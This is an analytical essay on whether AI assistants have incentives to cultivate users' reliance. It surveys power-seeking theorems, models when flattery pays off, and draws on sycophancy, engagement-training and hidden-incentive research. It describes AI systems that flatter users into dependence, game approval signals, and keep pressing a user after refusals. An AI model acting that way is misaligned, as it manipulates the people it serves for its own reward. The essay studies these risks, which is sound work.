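Thorstad reads Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis as conflating two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument that AI will take power needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

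The argument about advisors doesn't depend on that stronger claim, since an assistant can seek one driver's reliance without threatening humanity. But the four-road example shows only that reliance would be useful to the assistant, not that the assistant would pursue it. If training also rewards candid answers, an assistant may do better overall by telling the driver that the tunnel is unreliable, even if the driver then consults it less. How much protection such competing goals give depends on how strongly building reliance conflicts with them. Robbing a bank violates nearly everything else Thorstad values, whereas a friendly remark at the end of a correct answer might build reliance while barely interfering with an assistant's other goals.

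Thorstad also objects to the step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources at other people's expense, a step that Turner and colleagues offer as a conjecture. An argument about reliance doesn't need this step, because reliance is itself the resource. But his related point about the word "power" does apply to reliance. In Turner and colleagues' sense, a system gains power when it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or to save the whales. An assistant whose only goal is to get drivers home safely gains power in this sense when a reckless driver starts to follow it.

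### When positions can be ranked

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim that power is useful for most goals, and tries to find out how much of it is true. He describes a position by the sets of probabilities it lets an agent give to the possible outcomes. One position confers more power than another if it offers every set of probabilities the other does, and more. He allows any distribution of goals that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no goal in advance, and ignores agents that value every outcome equally. Under these conditions, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely than not to choose the position with more power.

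He also identifies a stronger condition. If moving from the smaller position to the larger one lets the agent raise the probability of any outcome at the expense of any other, almost every agent chooses the larger one. Reliance meets this condition if the driver, left alone, sometimes takes each of the four roads. The assistant can then always move some probability from a road that is worse for its goal to one that is better, so reliance helps with every goal except those for which all four roads are equally good. In the original example, reliance helped with only three quarters of goals because the driver always took the bridge.

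Another philosopher, Gallow, objects that results like these are close to tautologies, since an agent never has reason to refuse an ability that has no drawbacks. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is more powerful in the stronger sense. An assistant would then accept at least some risk of annoying a driver to get the driver to rely on it. But Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes and don't discount them for delay, so this reply assumes an advisor that looks ahead.

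His main reservation is that many positions have no ranking. Suppose a driver who has no favourite road picks one at random each morning. This driver might come to rely on the assistant in either of two ways:

- The driver lets the assistant rule out one road, then picks at random among the other three.
- The driver follows the assistant on a third of mornings and picks at random on the rest. The recommended road then has a probability of 1/2, and each of the others 1/6.

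If the city wants to keep cars off the old bridge, the veto is better for the assistant because it keeps the driver off the bridge every morning, while partial compliance does so on five mornings in six. If the assistant's goal is to put cars on the ring road, partial compliance is better because it succeeds half the time and the veto only a third of the time. These numbers come from applying Tarsney's proof to four outcomes. He calls an agent with the first kind of goal "easy to please", since most outcomes satisfy it, and an agent with the second kind "hard to please". He proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what agents will choose when nothing more is known about their goals.

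For advisors, this means the argument can compare more reliance with less of the same kind, but often can't compare one kind with another. It doesn't show in general whether an assistant gains more from a few drivers who obey it or from many who only avoid what it warns against. Building reliance also usually means giving up some immediate benefit, so the ranking doesn't settle whether the assistant does better with a message meant to build reliance or with a plain answer.

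Tarsney thinks that the claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An assistant has this power over a driver's route if the driver follows every direction. But Tarsney gives an example in which such power is harmless. Some friends ordering pizza are so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings they suggested. They all have absolute power over the pizza at once, because Tarsney's measure takes everyone else's behaviour as given. A person's guaranteed value, in Oberman's sense, by contrast, allows for the worst that the advisor could do. A driver who always defers has almost no guaranteed value left, even if the assistant is as mild as one of the friends.

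### Three ways to measure an advisor's power

The dispute over distributions affects which measure of power suits an advisor. Besides POWER, researchers use empowerment, which is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. Oberman starts from the dominance order, which is similar to Tarsney's simplest relation and ranks one position above another when it makes available every future that the other does. The table applies all three to the driver who picks roads at random when alone.

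| Measure | Driver ignores the assistant | Driver accepts a veto | Driver follows on a third of mornings | Driver always follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, random values | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Dominance order | lowest | middle, unranked | middle, unranked | highest |

All three measures rank ignoring the assistant lowest and full reliance highest. They differ only on the two positions in between, which POWER ranks equally, while empowerment ranks the veto higher. Oberman points out that, in general, measures of this kind can differ only where the dominance order gives no ranking.

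Another problem with using POWER for this purpose is that it counts luck. When nine assistants in ten favour the bridge and the driver always takes it, an ignored assistant has a POWER of 0.95 although it influences nothing. Oberman rejects POWER for this reason and because it needs a distribution over rewards. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. Oberman objects that empowerment has no connection to what anyone values and can't express how much a person has lost.

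### A narrower claim

Oberman avoids the dispute by using only the single approval reward, with no distribution over rewards. Oberman therefore can't say that reliance-seeking is common among possible goals, but considers this limit intentional rather than a drawback, because critics contest that general claim.

The exchange is worthwhile if real advisors receive rewards of this kind, because developers can measure approval, while nobody can observe a distribution over all possible goals. But the argument then depends heavily on the assumption that users who defer more rate the same answer higher. Without that assumption, the model's advisor has no incentive to build reliance. The narrower claim also doesn't address Thorstad's distinction between what is useful and what a system pursues. Oberman derives what the best policy for an approval reward would do, but doesn't show that training produces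 a system that follows such a policy.

Showing that more reliance is at least as good as less does not require the power-seeking theorems, and showing that the incentive is convergent does not require counting permutations. If people left alone sometimes choose each of the available options, reliance furthers every goal that distinguishes between those options, including the goals that well-meaning developers choose. The exceptions are goals about who makes the decision and cases where reliance itself brings penalties.

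We would need the theorems to make a forecast about an advisor whose goal nobody knows, and the critics' objections are strongest in that case. Even a correct forecast that advisors with most goals would gain would not be enough to predict how an advisor behaves. The gain in the four-road example ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 depending on what developers favoured, and a cultivating message is worth sending only if the gain over later rounds exceeds what the advisor loses now by sending it.

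## How far ahead an advisor must look before building reliance pays

### A model with two messages

To compare what a cultivating message gains later with what it costs now, Oberman uses a reduced model in which only the reliance share changes from round to round. In each round the advisor either answers as helpfully as it can or cultivates, by sending a message that is engaging and flattering but slightly less useful. Its reward is the user's approval of that round's message. Besides the discount factor, four numbers determine which choice earns more in the long run:

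- c is the approval that a cultivating message gives up now because it is less useful.
- η is how strongly a cultivating message builds reliance. It raises the reliance share by η(1 − ε), while an answer adds nothing.
- α is the approval that reliance adds. A user with a reliance share of ε gives any message αε more approval than a user who never follows the advice.
- δ is the rate at which reliance fades.

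For example, suppose α is 1, c and η are both 0.1, and reliance doesn't fade. A driver who has never followed the assistant gives its best answer an approval rating of 1 and a cultivating message 0.9. The cultivating message raises the reliance share from 0 to 0.1, so from the next morning on, the driver rates everything the assistant sends 0.1 higher.

### The break-even point

The value of one cultivating message, compared with answering in every round, works out as follows:

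1. In the present round, the advisor loses c.
2. In the next round, the reliance share is higher by η(1 − ε), so approval is higher by αη(1 − ε). Discounted by one round, this is worth γαη(1 − ε).
3. In each round after that, a fraction 1 − δ of the extra reliance remains and the discount factor applies once more. Each round's gain is therefore γ(1 − δ) times the gain of the round before.
4. Adding up all these gains gives γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

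The message pays for itself if this sum is larger than c. The sum is largest when ε is 0, because reliance then has the most room to grow. Setting ε to 0 and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Oberman proves that if an advisor's discount factor is at or below a threshold γ*, answering in every round is optimal for it, whatever the reliance share. Above γ*, the advisor does better by cultivating reliance, at least while reliance is low.

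When reliance doesn't fade, building it pays only if the advisor's effective horizon is longer than 1 + c/(αη) rounds. Ignoring discounting, c/(αη) is the number of later rounds needed to recover the cost. In the example it is 1, so the effective horizon must be longer than two rounds, and γ* is 0.5. If η is 0.01 instead, recovering the cost takes ten rounds and γ* rises to about 0.909, an effective horizon of 11 rounds.

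Oberman says that at this slower rate only an assistant with a long memory crosses the threshold. But the length of 11 rounds depends on what counts as a round. A driver who asks for directions every morning completes 11 rounds in less than two weeks, while someone chatting with an assistant may complete them in ten minutes. The rounds also have to belong to the same relationship, since in Oberman's model an early enough memory reset removes the incentive.

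### Why cultivation comes first and then stops

With γ at 0.55, just above the threshold in the first example, all later rounds together count for 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22 rounds. The advisor gives up 0.1 each time it sends a cultivating message. The first message raises the reliance share by 0.1, which is worth 0.122. The second raises it by only 0.09, because there is less room left, and this is worth 0.110. A third would raise it by 0.081, which is worth 0.099, slightly less than the advisor would give up. The advisor therefore cultivates for two rounds, bringing the reliance share to 0.19, and answers from then on.

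In general, without fading, cultivation stops once the reliance share reaches

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ).

The table uses this formula, with α at 1 and c and η at 0.1, for a user who starts with no reliance.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon in rounds | Stopping level | Cultivating messages | Final reliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.8 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.19 |
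| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.89 | 21 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 44 | 0.99 |

The stopping level approaches 1 as γ approaches 1. Each message causes the advisor a one-time loss, but the reliance it adds is permanent if reliance doesn't fade. With a long enough horizon, even a tiny increase in reliance eventually makes up for that loss, so the advisor benefits from raising reliance almost to 1.

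The cultivating messages come first because delaying them loses some of their benefit. How much a message adds depends on how many cultivating messages came before it, and answers sent in between don't change that. Sending the first message one round sooner brings one more round of extra approval, which adds 0.055 at γ = 0.55. The loss from sending it also comes a round sooner, but this makes it count for only 0.045 more. Oberman's proof repeatedly moves messages earlier in this way until all the worthwhile ones come first.

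At γ = 0.9, every message after the first 21 rounds is the most helpful answer available, so a reviewer who samples only later conversations will find no cultivation, even though the user's reliance share has already reached 0.89 by then.

Fading makes cultivation less attractive and can rule it out completely. If reliance fades at a rate of αη/c or more, the total gain from one message never makes up for what the advisor gives up to send it, however patient the advisor is. With α at 1, c at 0.1 and η at 0.01, a fading rate of 10 percent per round is enough to rule out cultivation. With slower fading, a sufficiently patient advisor never stops cultivating for good, because the reliance it has built keeps fading. For the four sets of parameters that Oberman checked, the advisor either alternates between answering and cultivating to hold reliance near some level, or cultivates in every round.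 That level is lower than the break-even calculation suggests, because later messages would have supplied some of the reliance that today's message adds. Oberman has no general proof of this pattern.

### Approval and outcomes

The reduced model does not fully support the argument that reliance is a form of power. In that argument, an advisor gains from reliance because people who follow its advice bring about the outcomes its goal favours. In the model, the advisor gains because users who rely on it rate it higher, and it would gain just as much if their decisions had no effect on anything.

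The approval route also requires α to be positive. If α is 0, the threshold is 1 and no advisor has a reason to cultivate. Kirk and colleagues (2025) give one reason for doubt in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In randomized trials with 3,534 participants, they adjusted the internal workings of AI models to make them seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks of exposure to relationship-seeking models, people's desire to continue ("wanting") diverged from how engaging or pleasant they found the experience ("liking"). People can evidently keep returning to an assistant without enjoying it correspondingly more. If advice works the same way, α could be small for an advisor that developers train on ratings and larger for one that they train on return visits. However, the trials concerned companionship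 more than advice, and wanting to talk to an assistant is different from following its recommendations.

The outcome route doesn't depend on any assumption about ratings. Each unit of reliance is worth 1 − h to the advisor, where h is again the probability that the user would choose the favoured option unaided. We can therefore replace α with 1 − h and measure c as a loss in the probability of the favoured option. Oberman doesn't make this substitution, so the figures that follow are new calculations from the same formula.

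Suppose the assistant that a city has tuned to keep drivers off the old bridge sends a cultivating message that lowers the chance of the ring road by one percentage point this morning (c = 0.01). Suppose also that η is 0.05 and reliance doesn't fade. For a driver who would take the ring road on 60 percent of mornings unaided, the first message raises that chance by two percentage points on every later morning. This makes up for the initial loss in half a morning, and γ* is about 0.33. For a driver who would take the ring road on 98 percent of mornings unaided, the gain is only a tenth of a percentage point. Making up for the loss takes ten mornings, and γ* is about 0.91. At γ = 0.95, cultivating reliance is worthwhile with both drivers, but the assistant stops doing so when the reliance share reaches 0.97 for the first driver and 0.47 for the second.

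So closer agreement between the user and the advisor's goal raises the threshold, as long as the advisor gives up a fixed amount to cultivate reliance. That assumption is questionable here. If the assistant's goal concerns only which road the driver takes, a badly chosen message does no harm on a morning when the driver ignores it. An assistant that nobody follows yet therefore loses nothing by cultivating reliance, whatever its discount factor.

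The immediate loss from building reliance can also depend on h. Suppose the assistant builds reliance by praising the driver and recommending whatever road the driver had in mind. It then loses ε(1 − h) this morning and gains η(1 − ε)(1 − h) on each later one. The factor 1 − h cancels, so the horizon needed to make this worthwhile is the same for a driver who mostly agrees with the city as for one who doesn't. With η at 0.05 and a reliance share ε of 0.2, the message is worth sending once the effective horizon is longer than six mornings.

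### Firms that invest in customers

Economists have long studied this trade-off in markets where customers find it costly to change supplier. *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1995) describes a firm's choice between a low price that wins market share and a high price that earns more from customers who are already locked in. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) defines the firm's value as its present profit plus the discounted value of the next period, which depends on how many customers it has now. If having more customers now makes the next period more valuable, the firm charges less than the price that would maximize its present profit.

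A cultivating message resembles the low price, and a user's reliance resembles a base of locked-in customers. Patience also has the same effect in both cases. Farrell and Klemperer cite evidence from Chevalier and Scharfstein that the most financially strained supermarket chains raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. A chain that urgently needs cash gives less weight to future customers, much like an advisor with a low γ.

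A firm, though, harvests by raising its price, which customers can see, whereas the advisor in the reduced model keeps giving its best answers and gets higher approval for them. Competition also matters more for firms. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that a monopolist would start with low prices, because its customers have nowhere else to go. But an advisor without competitors still competes with the user's own judgement.

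Another difference casts doubt on the patience threshold. Oberman notes that a firm's incentive to invest grows smoothly with its discount factor, with no threshold below which it disappears. A firm can cut its price by a penny, which costs it almost nothing when the price is near the most profitable one. The advisor in the model, however, can only send a full-strength cultivating message or none.

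Suppose the advisor could also send a half-strength message that builds half as much reliance and loses a quarter as much approval. In the first example, the threshold for this milder message is 0.33 instead of 0.5. For a message with a tenth of the strength that loses a hundredth as much approval, it is 0.09. An advisor with γ = 0.45, which never sends the full-strength message, would do better with some mild flattery than with none. The threshold stays at 0.5 only if the lost approval shrinks no faster than the reliance built. How ratings respond to small amounts of flattery therefore matters as much as the discount factor, and mild flattery may benefit even short-sighted advisors. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, moderately relationship-seeking models had the most appeal, so building some reliance may lose no approval at all.

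Oberman's advice model is also closely related to models of habit. In Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction, as Oberman describes it, past consumption builds up a stock that fades over time and makes present consumption more likely. The consumer plans ahead, and one who heavily discounts the future is more prone to addiction. In the advice model the advisor is the one who plans, so a patient advisor is more likely to build reliance. Combining the two would suggest that a patient advisor is most dangerous to an impatient user, but the advice model can't be used to test this because its user doesn't plan.

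### When building reliance costs nothing

If c is 0, the threshold falls to 0 and the stopping level rises to 1. An advisor that gives later rounds any weight then cultivates in every round. An advisor that gives them no weight is indifferent between the two messages, but it will also cultivate if users prefer the cultivating message to the plain answer.

Several studies suggest that this case is common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated sycophantic responses 9 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and said they were 13 percent more likely to use the same AI again for similar questions. In the model's terms, the first result makes c negative. The second weakly suggests that η is positive, since saying one would use an AI again is a weak measure of following its advice.

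Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed users for longer. After three weeks with a sycophantic AI, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Given a choice of response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

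Ratings from everyday use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, an AI assistant. Conversations that the researchers classified as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher thumbs-up rate than conversations overall. But because users rated whole conversations, and we don't know how they would have rated a different reply at the same point, the comparison can't show that the disempowering parts caused the higher ratings.

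These results concern approval, which c also measures. A message can be much worse for the user without losing the advisor any approval if the user doesn't notice. The same message may have a positive c when an expert rates it and a negative c when a flattered user does.

An advisor that cultivates reliance because users like the message now is not reliance-seeking, since it would send the same message if future reliance were worth nothing to it. The user's reliance grows just as fast as it would with a reliance-seeking advisor, but the remedy is different. Shortening the advisor's horizon would not change its choice, whereas changing how raters judge the present message could lead it to give the plain answer instead.

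### What the model leaves out

The reduced model exaggerates the advantage of cultivating because it assumes that good answers never build reliance. If a good answer instead builds reliance at half the rate of a cultivating message, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.5 to about 0.69, because an advisor that cultivates gives up the reliance a good answer would have built. If good answers build reliance at least as fast as flattery, an advisor seeking reliance has no reason to flatter unless users also prefer flattery now.

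*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) studies a case where reliance depends only on performance and the AI has no incentives. A learner delegates more tasks when the AI does them better than the learner would, and loses skill at delegated tasks through lack of practice. Nearly every learner eventually becomes either fully skilled and delegates nothing, or unskilled and delegates everything.

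The outcome depends on where the learner starts. With the default settings, a learner exactly as skilled as the AI recovers full skill if they begin by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and loses it if they begin with more. A better AI widens the range of starting points that end in lost skill. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show qualitative patterns, so the one-third threshold is only illustrative. But the model does show that heavy reliance and lost skill are not in themselves evidence that an advisor has cultivated someone's reliance.

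The user in Oberman's model also never considers why the assistant is so pleasant. In economics, the effect of foresight is clearest in work on pricing. Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, compares consumers who foresee that using a product will change their later tastes with consumers who don't. A monopolist does best by selling to the naive consumers below cost at first and above cost later. It charges those who foresee the change the cost of supplying each unit, plus a fixed fee. Foresight removes the below-cost initial price, but the firm still profits because the fixed fee takes the consumer's entire benefit.

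Users who recognize flattery as an attempt to build reliance might rate it lower and be less willing to follow the next recommendation. If this doubled c and halved η in the first example, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Users' suspicion would protect them less if they found it hard to tell the cultivating message from ordinary friendliness.

Finally, the model treats reliance as a single number, so a compliment about someone's driving builds reliance on all the assistant's advice. If the compliment builds reliance only on directions, and only one question in ten is about directions, it takes ten times as long to make up for what the assistant gives up by sending it. In the first example, that raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.909, as would making the message a tenth as effective. A general-purpose assistant would therefore gain most from building trust that carries over from one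 subject to another.

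## Whether today's advisors look that far ahead

The mathematics could be correct without describing any assistant now in use. If a message that cultivates reliance leaves the advisor worse off in the current round, sending it benefits the advisor only if the advisor gives later rounds enough weight. The objection is that training gives later rounds almost no weight. On this view, an assistant that appears to encourage a user's reliance has simply learned to please people.

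### How preference training sets the horizon

Developers usually finish training a language model on human preferences. Raters compare candidate responses, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this works well when people can judge success immediately, as with computer code, but otherwise rewards whatever pleases people in the current turn. They criticize the practice and want companies to offer a mode optimized for long-term well-being, but their account also provides most of the argument for the short-sightedness objection.

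Suppose raters compare two replies to a driver who asks for directions to work. The raters see the conversation so far and the two replies, but not whether the driver asks again tomorrow. A reply therefore gets no extra reward for making the driver more likely to return, and the discount factor between this reply and the next is effectively 0. If raters score whole conversations instead, the scores take later turns into account but still not tomorrow's conversation.

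Effects further in the future are difficult to reward. As Anderson and colleagues point out, platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did, because that requires following up with users. Even with such data, developers would have to work out which of many replies caused a good or bad month. Training therefore tends to use signals that are plentiful and immediate.

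The way people use assistants can shorten the horizon further. An assistant without memory can't tell a driver who has followed it for a year from one who opened it a minute ago. An assistant may also stop learning before anyone uses it. *Two notions of a goal* contrasts agents that learn continually with agents that have a training cut-off, which act after deployment but no longer learn. A driver's rewards don't change an assistant with a cut-off, however dependent the driver becomes.

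An assistant that pleases people out of habit would behave differently from one that seeks their reliance. The first would flatter a tourist leaving tomorrow as much as a commuter who will be back every morning. The second would flatter only the commuter if flattery lost it some approval.

### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

Alex Turner, who led the work on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. Turner argues that training doesn't generally produce agents like this. Reward changes a network by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and the resulting network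 need not value reward at all. An assistant trained on approval may therefore learn a friendly tone without coming to want approval.

Turner later restricted the claim to a family of training methods that includes PPO, a common way of training language models on preferences. The claim is also disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question another reader posted in response, reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the dispute.

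If Turner is right, we can't infer that an assistant plans to win approval just because it was rewarded for approval. But a short reward horizon is then less reassuring too, because a system that doesn't pursue its reward may have goals that extend past the point where the reward stops. For example, raters who prefer replies that take a user's projects seriously might produce an assistant that favours whatever makes those projects succeed next month. That assistant could have a reason to want the user to follow its advice, even though the raters looked only at single replies.

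### A test of short-sighted learners

Setting the discount factor to 0 may not make a system short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their results by changing the inputs they will receive later. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden from a learner that wouldn't learn the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In these terms, the short-sightedness objection is that an incentive to build reliance may be present, but that training hides it from the assistant.

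In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a learner plays a game against its own past self. In each round it cooperates or defects. Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point in the next round, so it works like a cultivating message with a patience threshold of 0.5. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should defect, and it fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

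Simple learning algorithms almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still counted only its present reward, but learners in large populations often cooperated.

The inner training compares actions, so it favours defecting, which earns a learner half a point more in any single round. But the outer loop compares whole learners, and it favours those that cooperate because a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The outer loop favoured cooperation even when it looked at only one round's reward, because a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated and is receiving the extra point for it.

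One algorithm, Q-learning, failed without any outer loop. It keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time with a discount factor of 0. Because the learner tended to repeat its actions, its estimate for defecting came largely from rounds that followed a defection, when defecting earns −0.5, and its estimate for cooperating came largely from rounds that followed cooperation, when cooperating earns 0. This sometimes hid the half-point advantage of defecting.

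Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then leaves the extra point to whichever learner comes next. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. However, with ten learners and an outer loop that acted every round, cooperation still reached 20 percent in some cases.

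The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where showing users an article increases their interest in its topic and changes which kinds of users stay. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This effect appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit their influence on users.

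Krueger and colleagues used toy environments and deliberately gave the systems an opportunity to invest in the future. Their results show that a system can behave as if it were doing so even when it is trained only on immediate results. The experiments didn't establish how often this happens, and none of them tested a language model.

### When a company chooses between versions

A company that tests several versions of an assistant and keeps the most popular one is running an outer loop of its own. Suppose one version always gives its best answer and another always cultivates. With the numbers from the first example of the two-message model, the answering version gets an approval of 1 per message. The cultivating version gets 0.9 on a user's first message, but its average passes the other version's by the fourth message and reaches about 1.58 over thirty. A company that compares the two over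 a month will choose the cultivating version, although each cultivating message got less approval than a plain answer would have at the same moment.

The result depends on how the company runs the comparison. If it picks a version at random for each message, users' average reliance is the same for both versions, and the answering version scores 0.1 higher. This random assignment is context swapping applied to a product test. If each user keeps one version throughout, the cultivating version benefits from the reliance it has built.

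At least one company, Meta, has described a test that keeps users with one version, in which it randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to one of three versions of a model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports the test, also proposes using predictions of users' reactions, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, to decide which versions to release. Across ten earlier versions, these predictions correlated at 0.95 with users' actual reactions. Anderson and colleagues add that companies have targets for retention, meaning how many users keep coming back, and that these targets reward continued use even when less use would be better for the user.

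Selecting among versions of an advisor is weak compared with training. In one training run, Han and colleagues made around 10,000 updates with 128 examples each, picking the best of four sampled responses for each example, which comes to over a million choices. A company that picks the best of four versions every month makes twelve choices a year. That is too few to produce an elaborate strategy for making people dependent, but enough to favour a warmer tone if some versions already have one.

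A version may also keep its users because it answers better, and a retention figure alone isn't enough to tell whether they stayed for better answers or for flattery. Companies can select for reliance over a longer horizon than the model's own training, and they have commercial reasons to do it. But the claim that they have produced reliance-building advisors this way is an inference.

### Training on live reactions

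In the Meta work, Han and colleagues trained on users' reactions instead of raters' judgements. They used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply, partly because it correlated with retention. A heart ratio ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active between days 8 and 14.

So the developers took later use into account when they chose the signal, but the reward itself scored only the present reply. A separate model used up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and nothing later, to predict whether that reply would receive a heart. Han and colleagues combined this score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In the live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the baseline, and the version with a moderate weight received 9.7 percent more.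 The largest increases were in emotional uses such as role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

Hearts are rare, however, so a 28 percent increase took them only from about 0.10 to 0.128 percent of messages. If hearts caused retention, and the 8 percent figure applied to the share of messages with a heart, this increase would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02 percent. The correlation also doesn't show that hearts cause retention, since people who like the chatbot may both give hearts and return.

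The system's learned behavior fits the short-sightedness objection well. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent in the baseline to 2.8 percent in the most heavily optimized version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both optimized versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. If the system had learned to prolong conversations, it would be unlikely to say goodbye early. A pleasant ending might bring some people back another day, but the reward didn't depend on whether they returned.

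Rewarding an advisor for whole conversations would lengthen its horizon. A cultivating message early in a long conversation could then lead to enough later reward to make up for what it lost at first, before the conversation ended. Han and colleagues suggest richer multi-turn signals and long-term measures such as retention, engagement and trust for future work, but warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

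Reliance can build up without persistent memory, because a driver who got good directions yesterday remembers that even if the assistant has no record of it. But memory can make a habit of pleasing more effective, since an assistant with a record of which compliments a user liked can repeat them. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that a system's earlier replies and inferences stay in the record of the interaction and increasingly shape its later replies, without any retraining. In Yao's example, an assistant has a record of its user's fear of losing a job, and it keeps pressing them to finish a report after they have repeatedly refused.

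Yao also claims that the system selects whatever reply will keep the user in the conversation. Yao's argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and this claim would need evidence about how developers trained the system. Oberman, too, treats memory and the length of a relationship as part of what sets an advisor's discount factor. Memory makes later effects available to the advisor, but its planning or training must still give them weight.

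### What a short horizon prevents

Even a perfectly enforced short horizon removes only some kinds of influence. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine systems that can change how people judge them. They find that the horizon has three effects, not all in the same direction.

A short training horizon can prevent a system from learning some kinds of influence. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps but developers train the system over five, it can't complete the change during training, so it can't learn that doing so increases its reward.

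A system with a short horizon may also gain nothing by influencing people. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. He dislikes the material at first, so the system loses 100 points, but once he has changed, it gains 100 for each further item and comes out ahead from the third round. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system with a long enough horizon will always influence the person if doing so raises its average reward in the long run.

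But a system with a short horizon can also miss the later drawbacks of influencing people. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less afterwards, so a system that counts only the immediate click will show it. One with a longer horizon will avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason, but they add that a longer horizon might remove clickbait and also reward the system for encouraging addiction.

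An advisor's flattery can resemble clickbait. A driver whose assistant praises their choice of road every morning may enjoy it for a week and then stop believing any of its recommendations. Training on single replies would reward this flattery, while training over months would discourage it. Carroll and colleagues similarly describe sycophancy as influence that a system can exert within one step by fitting its reply to what it can infer about the person.

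Carroll and colleagues also show that a system may be less short-sighted than its design suggests. Suppose a navigation service always sends the message predicted to lead to the most uses over the next month, without planning any later messages. The month's total still depends on those later messages, so each time developers retrain the predictor on new data, its predictions reflect how the latest version behaves later in the month. Carroll and colleagues prove that repeating this cycle leads to the same behaviour as planning for the whole month, provided the predictions become accurate enough. They conclude that such a system's effective horizon is the longest period covered by any measure it optimizes.

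Carroll and colleagues give a practical example, a recommender that YouTube described in 2016, which chose videos by expected watch time. They caution that good predictions are hard to obtain, that users change in the meantime, and that real recommenders filter and reorder their results. The same process could arise in advisors that run on language models if developers began to train them on retention.

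### Long tasks and long relationships

The growing "time horizons" reported for AI systems don't refute the objection, because they measure the length of tasks the systems can complete, not how far ahead the systems look. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks.

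A model's time horizon measures its ability, while the discount factor measures how much later effects on a user count. A model may be able to complete a two-day programming job even though its training rewarded only whether the program worked. A video recommender that can't write a sentence may have been tuned for years to keep people watching. So a 16-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model gives any weight to what its user will do 16 hours from now.

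The two can become connected when a person takes part in a long task. Suppose an assistant works on a project for a day, asks the user to approve thirty decisions along the way, and is rewarded in training only for the finished result. All thirty decisions then belong to one episode. If the user's objections tend to lower the final score, training will favour early messages that make the user quicker to approve later ones. This requires no memory and no reward from the following day. METR's estimates can't show whether developers train this way, but training for longer tasks gives them more opportunity to.

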